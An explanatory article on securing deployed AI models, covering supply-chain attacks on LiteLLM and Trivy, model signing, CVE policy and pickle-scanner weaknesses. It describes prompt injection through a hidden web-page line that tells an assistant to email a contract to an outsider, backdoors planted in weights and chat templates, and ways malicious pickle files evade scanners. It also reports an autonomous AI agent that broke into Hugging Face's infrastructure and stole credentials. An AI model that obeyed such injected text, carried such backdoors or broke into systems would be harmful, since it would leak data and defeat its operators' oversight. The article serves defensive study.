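# Vulnerability scanning, anomaly detection and secure updates for deployed AI models

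## The parts of a deployed AI system and the checks made on them

Vulnerability scanning, anomaly detection and secure updating are three kinds of security work for deployed AI models. Scanning means examining a model and the software around it for flaws, preferably before anyone depends on it. Anomaly detection means watching the running system for unusual or hostile activity. Secure updating means making sure, usually with digital signatures, that the server runs only approved versions of the model, including after an update. Ordinary software security has used all three for decades. They are harder to apply to AI because most of a language model is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them, as a programmer can by reading a program.

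A deployed AI system consists of a model in use, together with its files, serving software, instructions, tools and data sources. All of these need protecting, because an attacker who controls one may not need the others.

A hypothetical company runs an assistant for its own staff. Its engineers downloaded the model rather than training it themselves. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the model's learned numbers for anyone to run, and the engineers chose a compressed copy that fits on the company's own machines. Staff send the assistant 100,000 requests a day, and it can search the company's documents, open web pages and send e-mail. Nothing about this set-up is unusual.

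### Following one request

An employee pastes in a link and asks whether a supplier's delivery terms match the contract on file. The text the model processes is much longer than this one-sentence request, and several people have contributed to it.

The request goes first to the serving software, the program that receives requests, runs the model and returns its output. This software puts the company's system prompt before the employee's question. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions on whom the assistant serves, which folders it may open and what it should decline to do. At this stage the conversation is still a list of separate messages, each labeled with a role (system, user or assistant).

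A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it cannot use a list of messages directly. A chat template, a small program shipped with the model, joins the messages into one text and inserts markers where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, gives the example of two models built on the same base that use quite different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template can also end the text with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the employee's question instead of answering it.

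The chat template is a program with conditions and loops that runs on every request, though most people take it for formatting. Filters that check what users type do not check the text the template adds. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that fewer than ten extra lines in a template are enough to give a model hidden instructions whenever a request contains a chosen phrase.

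Next the tokenizer, which has a fixed vocabulary, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The serving software then combines these numbers with the model's weights through many layers of arithmetic. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model computes, and a mid-sized model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The arithmetic produces many intermediate values, called activations, and finally a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

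For this question, the model first outputs a line in an agreed format that calls a tool, here the one that opens web pages. The serving software fetches the supplier's page, adds its text to the conversation as a new message, and runs the longer conversation through the template, the tokenizer and the weights again. A second tool call brings in the contract, and the model then writes its reply.

Several people could have manipulated that reply. The employee could have typed something crafted to get around the system prompt. The person who wrote the supplier's web page, who has no account at the company and may never have heard of it, could have included a line in white letters on a white background instructing any AI assistant to email the contract to an outside address. The model receives that line as tokens, just as it receives the company's own instructions, and Fogel and colleagues, citing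 earlier research, note that models cannot reliably tell the two apart. This is an example of prompt injection, which is text in a model's input, often from a web page or document, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An administrator inside the company could have used a simpler method and edited the system prompt on the server.

Serving software typically depends on many packages that other people maintain, and a company that installs it is trusting all of those people. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that passes requests on to language models. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to the advisory circulated in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), the attackers had obtained an access token through another dependency, the security scanner Trivy, and their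 code collected private keys, passwords and cloud credentials from any machine that imported the package. At the invented company, that code would have run on the machine through which all 100,000 daily requests pass, without altering any model file.

### Following one update

The files stay on the server between requests until somebody replaces them. Some months later, the model's developer releases a better version, and the company wants it.

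The developer's own release usually holds the weights at full precision, often 16 bits each, so eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores them in fewer bits. In a typical scheme, the software picks one step size for each small block of weights and records each weight as a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.12, a weight of 0.81 is stored as 7, and the model uses 0.84 when it runs. At four bits per weight, the file shrinks to a little over 4 gigabytes. Nearly every weight is then slightly off, so the file can't be verified by comparing it byte for byte with the original.

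Often someone other than the developer does this conversion. Fogel and colleagues describe an ecosystem that relies heavily on community members to make the quantized files people run. These volunteers upload the files to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. So the company's "update from the developer" may well be a stranger's conversion of it, and a high download count is often the only sign that the stranger converted it honestly.

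The harm a model artifact (any file shipped as part of a model) can do when loaded depends partly on its format. Pickle, a Python format, was for years the usual way to save a model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries them out. These instructions can import and call functions, so the file's author can run code of their choosing on the machine that loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this harmlessly with a friend's message that loads correctly, but only after an extra line of code has run and printed a taunt. An attacker's code could run without printing anything.

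Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that risk. A safetensors file contains a header of up to 100 megabytes, which describes the numbers, followed by the raw numbers. Nothing in the file is executable, so loading it cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that it is now the default format on the hub. The guarantee covers only loading, and no file format can control how the model behaves when it answers questions.

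The invented company uses neither of these; its model comes as GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* defines as a single file containing a model's metadata and its tensors (arrays of numbers, here the weights). Fogel and colleagues found in April 2026 that GGUF accounted for roughly nine in ten quantized models on the hub. The metadata includes the chat template, which is a program, so the company receives code along with the weights. People do abuse this. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models.

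Someone could tamper with a model at many points between the developer and the server. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), singles out the risk that an insider at the developer alters the model after training and before publication. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. The volunteer who quantizes the model could change the weights or the template. An attacker could also steal the volunteer's hub account or, if the volunteer has deleted it, take over the name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could re-register abandoned names on Hugging Face and recreate the old path, so that a server set to fetch a model by name alone would download the attacker's files.

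The hub that hosts a model can also be compromised. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure through a malicious dataset and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but an intruder with other aims might have tried to alter them. After a company downloads a model, the file stays on a disk for months, where anyone with the right permissions can access it.

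Hashes and signatures close many of these openings. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single byte of the file changes the fingerprint. According to Gan and Ghodsi, such functions are useful for security because it is difficult to find two inputs with the same fingerprint or to work back from a fingerprint to an input. In practice, an attacker therefore cannot build a poisoned file that matches a clean file's hash.

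A hash alone is not enough, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature makes such a swap detectable. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that hash and was made with the secret key. A model is usually several files, so CoSAI recommends one signature over a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. The company's server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its disk and compares them with those in the manifest, ideally just before loading the model.

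If the files match their signature, nobody has altered them between signing and checking. The check would detect changes made by someone who broke into the hub, or by an administrator, unless the administrator could also switch off the check. But a signature covers only the files its maker signed, so the developer's signature on the original release does not cover the volunteer's GGUF file, whose bytes are different.

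### Three questions

No test can establish that a system like this one is secure. The available tools answer narrower questions:

- Does this system contain a weakness? Engineers look for one by scanning the files, by sending the model prepared attacks and by examining the weights, mostly before the model goes into service.
- Is it behaving unusually? Here the evidence comes from the running system: requests, outputs, tool calls, activations, logs.
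- Is it the version that the company approved? Hashes, signatures and the records that go with them bear on this one.

A good result on one of these checks does not guarantee a good result on the others. Suppose an employee of the developer secretly trains a backdoor into the new version. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. This one makes the model recommend a fraudulent payment whenever a request mentions a certain invoice code. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, signs the release. This time the company takes the developer's own files and quantizes them itself. The signature is valid because these are exactly the files the developer meant to publish. The model still has the backdoor, but none of the 100,000 requests on the first day contains the code, so the model behaves normally and monitoring detects nothing unusual.

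People who build signing systems acknowledge this limit. CoSAI writes that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness", and Hugging Face tells users that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

Failing one check, like passing one, does not show how a system would do on the others. If an engineer corrects a typing error in the chat template, the hash changes and the hash check fails, though the system is no weaker than before. When the finance department pastes in spreadsheets all day at the end of the quarter, the traffic may differ from anything on record, even though the model is the approved one and has no known flaw.

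LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 is a real case of a valid signature on malicious contents, though in a software package and not a model. LiteLLM reported that on 21 October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a version containing malware that steals credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the break-in to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where the project keeps its code. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that stolen tokens let the attackers both submit the malicious packages and approve them. Because the signature was LiteLLM's own, a customer who checked it before installing would have had no reason to stop.

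## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Security engineers use the word "vulnerability" for at least five different things, and a tool that finds one of them may be useless for finding the others.

A software flaw is a mistake in the code that loads or serves a model. In 2026 LiteLLM learned through its bug bounty program of a flaw in the code that checks a caller's key. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a caller's text runs as a database command. LiteLLM traced the flaw to versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 and fixed it in 1.83.7.

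An unsafe configuration lets attackers in even though the code itself contains no mistake. LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. In the week of the October attack, staff had relaxed this rule to ship fixes more often, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker's stolen tokens were therefore enough to publish the malicious release. Jensen and Wang add that one of the stolen tokens belonged to the organization's owner, so the attacker could have lifted the restriction anyway.

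A malicious file is one built to do harm, like the package from that release. The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Deleting it did not protect people whose credentials had already been stolen. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

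A planted backdoor is just as deliberate, but it sits in the weights, where there is no code to read.

Finally, a model can have a behavioural weakness that nobody planted. The main example is susceptibility to prompt injection. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for it, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, which explains that developers design language models to treat all instructions as legitimate.

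The practical differences appear when engineers try to get rid of the problem.

| | Can engineers locate it? | Can they patch it? | Can they retest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes, in particular lines of code | Yes, with a new version | Yes; the old attack either works or fails |
| Unsafe configuration | Yes, in a setting | Yes, by changing the setting | Yes, though someone may change it back |
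| Malicious file | Yes, once somebody recognizes it | No; they delete it and replace any stolen credentials | Yes, by comparing hashes with a clean copy |
| Planted backdoor | Rarely | Most reliably by replacing the weights | Only if they know the trigger |
| Weakness of behaviour | No | In part; training and filters make attacks fail more often | Only as a success rate over many attempts |

An engineer can test a patch for an SQL injection by repeating the attack on the patched version. The same test shows very little for a prompt injection, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and a small rewording may succeed where the original failed.

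People often call something "safe" when they have ruled out only one of the five. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed version 1.82.6 as verified safe. Its staff had scanned the package for traces of the malware and compared it with the source code, and they were right that it didn't contain the malware. But 1.82.6 is also one of the versions with the SQL injection flaw, which nobody had yet made public.

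### Should a model's behaviour get a number?

The main public list of flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2026-42208 for LiteLLM's SQL injection, so that suppliers, researchers and customers know they mean the same flaw. Several hundred organizations, many of them software suppliers, are authorized to assign the numbers. Scanners depend on these numbers, so it matters which of the five kinds qualify for one.

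The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. Insecure default settings should normally count, but a risky change that an authorized user makes to a well-documented setting should not. General-purpose malware never counts, though a legitimate product that someone has modified to become malicious may. Nobody may accept or refuse a flaw solely because of the type of technology, including AI.

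This leaves the status of behavioural weaknesses open, and people disagree about it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the case against numbering them. When a model obeys a hostile prompt, it is performing inference as designed, and the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or spot the attack. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where engineers blame the application that passed on the attacker's text and not the database that ran it. NVIDIA's other argument is about usefulness. A number should help users find and fix a problem in one particular product, but practically every model is open to adversarial prompts, so an entry for one model would only restate what everyone knows. NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned, because these are a specific artifact that people can track. (NVIDIA publishes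 models of its own, so it has a stake in the answer.)

The CVE Program's working group on AI leaned toward the same view in draft guidance presented to the CVE Board (2025), stressing that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

Recording a model's flaws as vulnerabilities helps operators, who can't look up a problem that has no name. Even when all models share a flaw, some are easier to exploit than others, and a customer can act on the news that a particular attack works against one version and mostly fails against the next. But these flaws are hard to fit into a standard entry. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, from a security company that considers CVE's coverage of AI only partial, acknowledges that the usual entry assumes a clear root cause, reproducible steps, affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. With a language model, the same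 prompt can give different outputs, and the cause may lie in the weights, the tools, the data or the hosting. The choice of weakness category also depends on the cause. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* advises using the prompt-injection entry when software has assembled a prompt carelessly, and considering a different one for jailbreaks or for third-party text that the software should not have trusted.

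Organizations already assign vulnerability identifiers to some prompt injections. One in GitLab, a software development platform, let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, and the entry in GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the exact versions affected. Another, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, let a crafted prompt bypass the step requiring human consent before code runs; GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* advises users to upgrade to 0.8.5. Both entries fit NVIDIA's position, since each concerns an application that its supplier could fix. CVE-2026-4399 fits less clearly. According to PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)*, an attacker could write instructions that looked compliant but hid conditions that drew out forbidden responses. This is very close to an ordinary jailbreak, although the identifier still applies to a chatbot product and not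 to a set of model weights.

Two of the CVE rules seem more important to this dispute than the one that mentions AI. Under the first, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a developer could reasonably describe a model's trained refusals that way. The second covers flaws that many products share because they use the same functionality. Each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number if a secure way to use it exists; otherwise, one number covers them all. The numbering of prompt injection flaws therefore depends on whether there is a secure way to use a language model. If limiting a model's tools is enough, every application that fails to do so should get its own number, but if nothing is enough, the whole technology would get a single entry that would help no one.

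The first position seems more useful, at least for now, because it gives somebody something to fix. It also means that the hypothetical company won't find the hidden line on its supplier's web page in any list of vulnerabilities. If its assistant can email a contract to an outside address without anyone's consent, the company has to find and change that itself.

### What the law and the standards ask for

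The CVE question is unsettled, but European law already covers vulnerabilities specific to AI. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Technical solutions for "AI specific vulnerabilities" must include, where appropriate, measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Backdoors and behavioural weaknesses therefore count as vulnerabilities under the Act, whether or not anyone can patch them. The Act does not name prompt injection here, but it fits the wording about inputs fairly well.

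The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. An assistant that only searches contracts would probably not be high-risk.

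The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. These include keeping an inventory of AI assets, securing the supply chain, testing before release, providing security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour. A major update counts as a new version of the model and needs testing again, which is sensible when nobody can tell from the weights what an update has changed. NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The voluntary profile applies the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including the framework's call to identify, validate and record vulnerabilities in an organization's assets. Like the ETSI standard, it relies on the organization knowing what it is running.

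### Matching an inventory against a list

An ordinary vulnerability scanner first builds an inventory, usually called a bill of materials, of every package on the machine and its version. Two common formats have been extended to AI, CycloneDX with a machine-learning version called the ML-BOM and SPDX with an AI profile. Both add records for models and datasets, with details such as a model's type, training data and known limitations.

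Each component then needs an identifier that means the same thing to everyone, such as a package URL. If the invented company still runs the LiteLLM version from March, LiteLLM's entry is `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6`. The scanner looks up the package in its lists of known flaws and checks whether the version falls in an affected range. Here it finds CVE-2026-42208, which affects versions between 1.81.16 and 1.83.6, so the company should upgrade.

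The scanner also finds CVE-2026-35030, a way around the login check that LiteLLM rated critical and fixed in version 1.83.0. The flaw affects only installations that have enabled one particular login method, which is off by default. If the company never enabled it, the scanner has still matched the version correctly, but the flaw poses no danger. The scanner compared only version numbers, and it would have to check the settings too to determine whether anyone could exploit the flaw.

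Matching can also fail when names differ. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component with the products that contain it, and leave staff to sort out false alarms by hand. The problem is worse for models because a volunteer's GGUF conversion has a different name and hash from the developer's release. An entry about one would not match the other unless somebody had recorded the connection.

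Vulnerability databases currently have few entries about models. A record of the models a company runs is still worth keeping, because if researchers later find that a file is malicious, the company can check in minutes whether it ever ran that file.

### A safeguard in the wrong place

This method works best on flaws in the software that loads models. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generating models, had several such flaws in 2026. People download it about seven million times a month. Some models need custom Python code, which their developers put in the repository next to the weights. Running a stranger's code is dangerous, so the library is supposed to refuse unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

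Researchers at Zafran found that a repository's code could run even with the setting off. The library ran its check while downloading the model but loaded the custom code later, in a separate step. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), any route that skipped the download function also skipped the check. Loading a model from a copy already on disk was one such route.

Another flaw depended on timing. The library fetched information about the repository in two requests but checked only the first response. According to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between the two requests, and the attack worked only on a first download. The owner of a popular repository could still exploit the flaw by briefly making the change and then undoing it, counting on some downloads to be between the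 two requests when the change was made.

Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the dangerous code was in a different file. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 0.38.0 by putting the check where the code loads, so that every route passes through it. Its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), offers some workarounds but describes upgrading as "the only complete remediation". An inventory scanner can therefore flag any version below 0.38.0. Zafran also reported a parallel flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models, which Hugging Face had acknowledged by late July.

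### Flaws that nobody has listed

A scanner that checks software against a list of known vulnerabilities can't detect a flaw until it is listed. Zafran reported the first two Diffusers flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face released the fixed version on 1 May, and the CVE entries followed later that month. For more than six weeks, a company could have scanned its machines every night without finding the flaws, even though Zafran and Hugging Face knew about them. Anyone else who had discovered them could have exploited them during that time.

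Finding a new flaw takes an audit of the code, which used to take a specialist weeks. AI systems now do much of this work. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July forum on the subject. Those who answered its polls reported sharply higher workloads and more effort to separate real findings from noise. Participants also complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated flaws. Ken Williams of Broadcom said AI tools were producing substantially more findings in both open and closed software. The polls are obviously biased because people with a growing backlog are more likely to attend. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security looked instead at how many CVE entries organizations publish. He found signs of recent growth but warned against reading too much into anecdotes. People must review a finding before it becomes an entry, so the number of published entries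 probably understates how much discovery has sped up.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers to the flaws their AI systems find, for an initial six months. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited LiteLLM's code in late 2026, in a program it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM planned to release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks and is sending the most severe ones to a private registry first. It argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a published patch into a working attack before most users have upgraded. That may well be right, but it leaves the public list deliberately incomplete. A company that scans against that list will miss the worst flaws while other customers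 are already installing the fixes.

Finding more flaws still helps the invented company in the long run, because each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to exploit. In the meantime, the company needs defenses that don't depend on knowing what the flaws are. Jeremy Powell, security chief at the log-management company Sumo Logic, told Mascellino that the defenses that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", such as restricting which outside addresses a server may contact, dividing the network into segments and protecting credentials.

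### When the scanner is the way in

A scanner is also software, and it often has broad access to the systems it examines. Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, does the kind of matching described above, and many projects run it automatically whenever they build their code.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and stole an access token. The Trivy team discovered this and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made script, which they usually request by version label. The attackers also changed 76 of the script's 77 labels to point to their own code, so even projects that had requested versions from years earlier got the malware without changing anything.

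Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes a replacement script of 204 lines. Lines 4 to 105 collected passwords, keys and tokens from the machine and sent them to the attackers. The remaining lines ran the genuine scan, so users saw the report they expected, and it may well have been accurate. A scanner's output cannot reveal this kind of compromise, because the theft does not change it.

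LiteLLM was among the projects that ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that allowed the compromised scanner to compromise LiteLLM. LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, every step of its build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the scanner could read but did not need. In this section's terms, the compromised scanner was a malicious file and the three weaknesses were unsafe configurations. On 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers uploaded the two malicious LiteLLM versions straight to PyPI.

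PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but not because a scanner found them. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware, which kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The advisory that Schaumann circulated, with an identifier that scanners could match, came out the next day. By then the packages were gone from PyPI and remained only on the machines of people who had installed them.

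LiteLLM has since separated its security scans from its release publishing, so a compromised scanner can no longer reach the publishing credentials. Aqua Security advises users to request its script by the hash of the exact code rather than by a version label, which whoever controls the project can point at different code. The invented company can do both, and it should also list its scanners in its own inventory. Aqua Security published the list of safe Trivy versions on 20 March, four days before the attack on LiteLLM's users. But a scan of the finished product would not have flagged the bad version, because Trivy is used in the build and isn't shipped with the product.

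## Scanning model files for hidden code and instructions

Inventory scanners work for packages that have names and version numbers. A model that a stranger uploaded last week isn't on any list of known flaws, so a scanner has to inspect the file itself. The checks it should run depend on the file format. A pickle file can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads it. GGUF, the format the invented company uses, is not designed to run code on loading, but attackers have found other ways to exploit it.

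### How loading a pickle file runs code

Suppose an engineer at the company wants a second, smaller model to sort incoming documents and finds one saved with pickle. The file is a program. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 instructions in pickle's language. Python's loader carries out the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest value first.

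Most of the instructions do simple things, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list. But pickle can save almost any Python object, and rebuilding an object often means calling the function that constructs it. To restore the fraction 3/4, for example, the file puts the names of Python's fractions module and its fraction-making function on the stack. One instruction replaces the names with the function itself. The file then adds the values 3 and 4 to the stack, and another instruction calls the function with them.

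The language lets a file name any function. An attacker's file can name the function that runs operating-system commands instead of the one that makes fractions, and supply a command in place of the 3 and the 4. The loader then calls the function, and the command runs with all the rights of whoever loaded the model. Six of the 68 instructions can import or call something in this way, but a loader cannot refuse all six because legitimate files need them too.

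People have known about this danger for well over a decade but still use pickle because it is convenient and comes with Python. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. They also cite an earlier finding that 95% of the malicious models observed on the hub were pickle-based.

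### Reading the instructions without following them

A scanner can examine the program without running it. Python includes a module that translates a pickle's bytes into a readable list of instructions, and most scanners read this kind of list and note every function the file would import. For the document sorter, the scanner might find three functions: one that rebuilds arrays of weights, one that makes a dictionary, and one that runs system commands. Loading a model doesn't require running system commands, so the engineer should delete the file.

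Real cases are harder to judge, because a function's name does not show how the file will use it. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but Hugging Face's Transformers library also uses it in a settings file that it saves automatically during training. Scanners that treat `getattr` as unsafe therefore flag many harmless files. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of flags on Hugging Face are wrong.

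PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face relies on most, and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, work mainly from blocklists of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run commands or contact other machines. This approach catches a file that calls a listed function directly, but misses one that calls it through an unlisted function. Many functions in Python's libraries call listed functions for legitimate reasons.

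Liu, Meng and colleagues measured that gap in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (USENIX, 2026). They searched Python's standard library and three packages that AI practitioners commonly have installed. Their tool, PickleCloak, first used program analysis to discard functions an attacker could not control, then had a language model try to exploit the rest. This produced 104 working exploits, and manual work raised the total to 133. PickleScan missed 98% of them and ModelScan missed all of them. Protect AI's online service did best but missed 89%. Protect AI has upgraded that service since the researchers reported their findings, but a language model can presumably find more such functions with about as little effort.

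An allowlist blocks every import that nobody has approved. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the firm built one from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. The firm found that most of these files use the same few imports. To qualify as safe, an imported function must be unable to run code, read or set parts of other objects, import anything further, or start another loading routine. In the firm's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, but Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by injecting attacks into files from the clean set.

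Liu and colleagues object that no allowlist can keep up with AI libraries, which constantly add functions. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) adds that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off. JFrog, a security company, prefers a blocklist that a research team keeps up to date, and it sells one.

How much these objections matter depends on who is scanning. At Fickling's 1% false positive rate, a hub receiving 1.3 million pickle files would face about 13,000 false alarms, whereas a company loads only a handful of models a year. When Liu and colleagues examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025, they found four that called functions on neither of the hub's lists, and all four were harmless. An engineer could clear four alarms in an afternoon, so the allowlist seems clearly better for the invented company.

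Hugging Face keeps both kinds of list and shows users any import that appears on neither. Users must then decide whether the import is safe, and most lack the knowledge to do so. Liu and colleagues point out that many exploitable functions have innocent-looking names, and that users who have seen many harmless warnings stop reading them.

### Learning from examples, or controlling the loader

SafePickle classifies a file by the proportion of each type of instruction in it, without using names. Its classifier was trained on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. The idea is that a file built to attack has a different mix of instructions from one built to store weights, whatever functions it calls.

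SafePickle scored an F1 of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are right. But the two scores don't seem comparable. SafePickle's published rates fit a test on 146 files, in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 of 82% for malicious files, and 90% only after averaging with the score for harmless files. The existing scanners' scores appear to cover malicious files alone, so the like-for-like comparison is probably 82% against 63%.

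The classifier does worse on unfamiliar files. Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection, then tested it on a collection of 255 harmless and 82 malicious files from another study, PickleBall. It wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless files and had a lower F1 score than PickleScan. It caught all nine evasive files that the team recreated from Liu and colleagues' work. None of the paper's four experiments includes an attacker who knows how the classifier works and adjusts a file's proportions to evade it.

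A restricted loader replaces Python's ordinary loader and refuses forbidden imports while it reads the file. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a weights-only mode that permits only what is needed to restore weights and has been the default since version 2.6. Ohayon and colleagues cite the PickleBall study's finding that this mode prevents 15% of the files on Hugging Face from loading. PickleBall is designed to let more files load. It analyses the source code of each AI library to work out which calls that library's models need. However, someone has to prepare a policy for every library, and one file in five still failed in Ohayon and colleagues' test.

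| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 97% | 7% |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 100% | 100% |
| Fickling | Rule-based warnings | 88% | 43% |
| Fickling (maker's own test) | Allowlist | 100% | 1% |
| SafePickle | Classifier trained on other files | 93% | 39% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 100% | 20% |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader | Not reported | 15% |

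Except for Fickling's allowlist and the weights-only mode, these are Ohayon and colleagues' results on the PickleBall files. They are rough, because some of the percentages cannot come from 82 malicious files, and the team seems to have scored some tools on fewer. ModelScan's perfect detection rate is uninformative here, because a program that flagged every file without reading it would have achieved the same rate. PickleScan wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless files in this collection but every harmless file in SafePickle's own collection, so a false positive rate measured on one set of files is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

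### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even a complete blocklist would miss some attacks, because the scanner and the loader are separate programs, usually written by different people, and can interpret the same bytes differently. JFrog notes that PickleScan works only if it reads a file exactly as PyTorch would. An attacker can look for a file that the scanner misreads and the loader accepts.

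ReversingLabs, a security company, found two such files on Hugging Face in early 2025. Both contained code that would give an attacker remote control of the machine, and Hugging Face had not flagged either as unsafe. The code was at the start of the pickle, and the pickle was broken shortly after it. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error and no warning. Python's loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the attacker's code ran before the loader reached the broken part and stopped.

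ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a text file to disk. PickleScan flagged the intact version. When ReversingLabs added one byte near the end, the scanner reported an error without identifying the dangerous function, but loading the file still wrote the text to disk. The two models on the hub looked more like a trial run than a campaign. They used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, which is probably another reason PickleScan missed them. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

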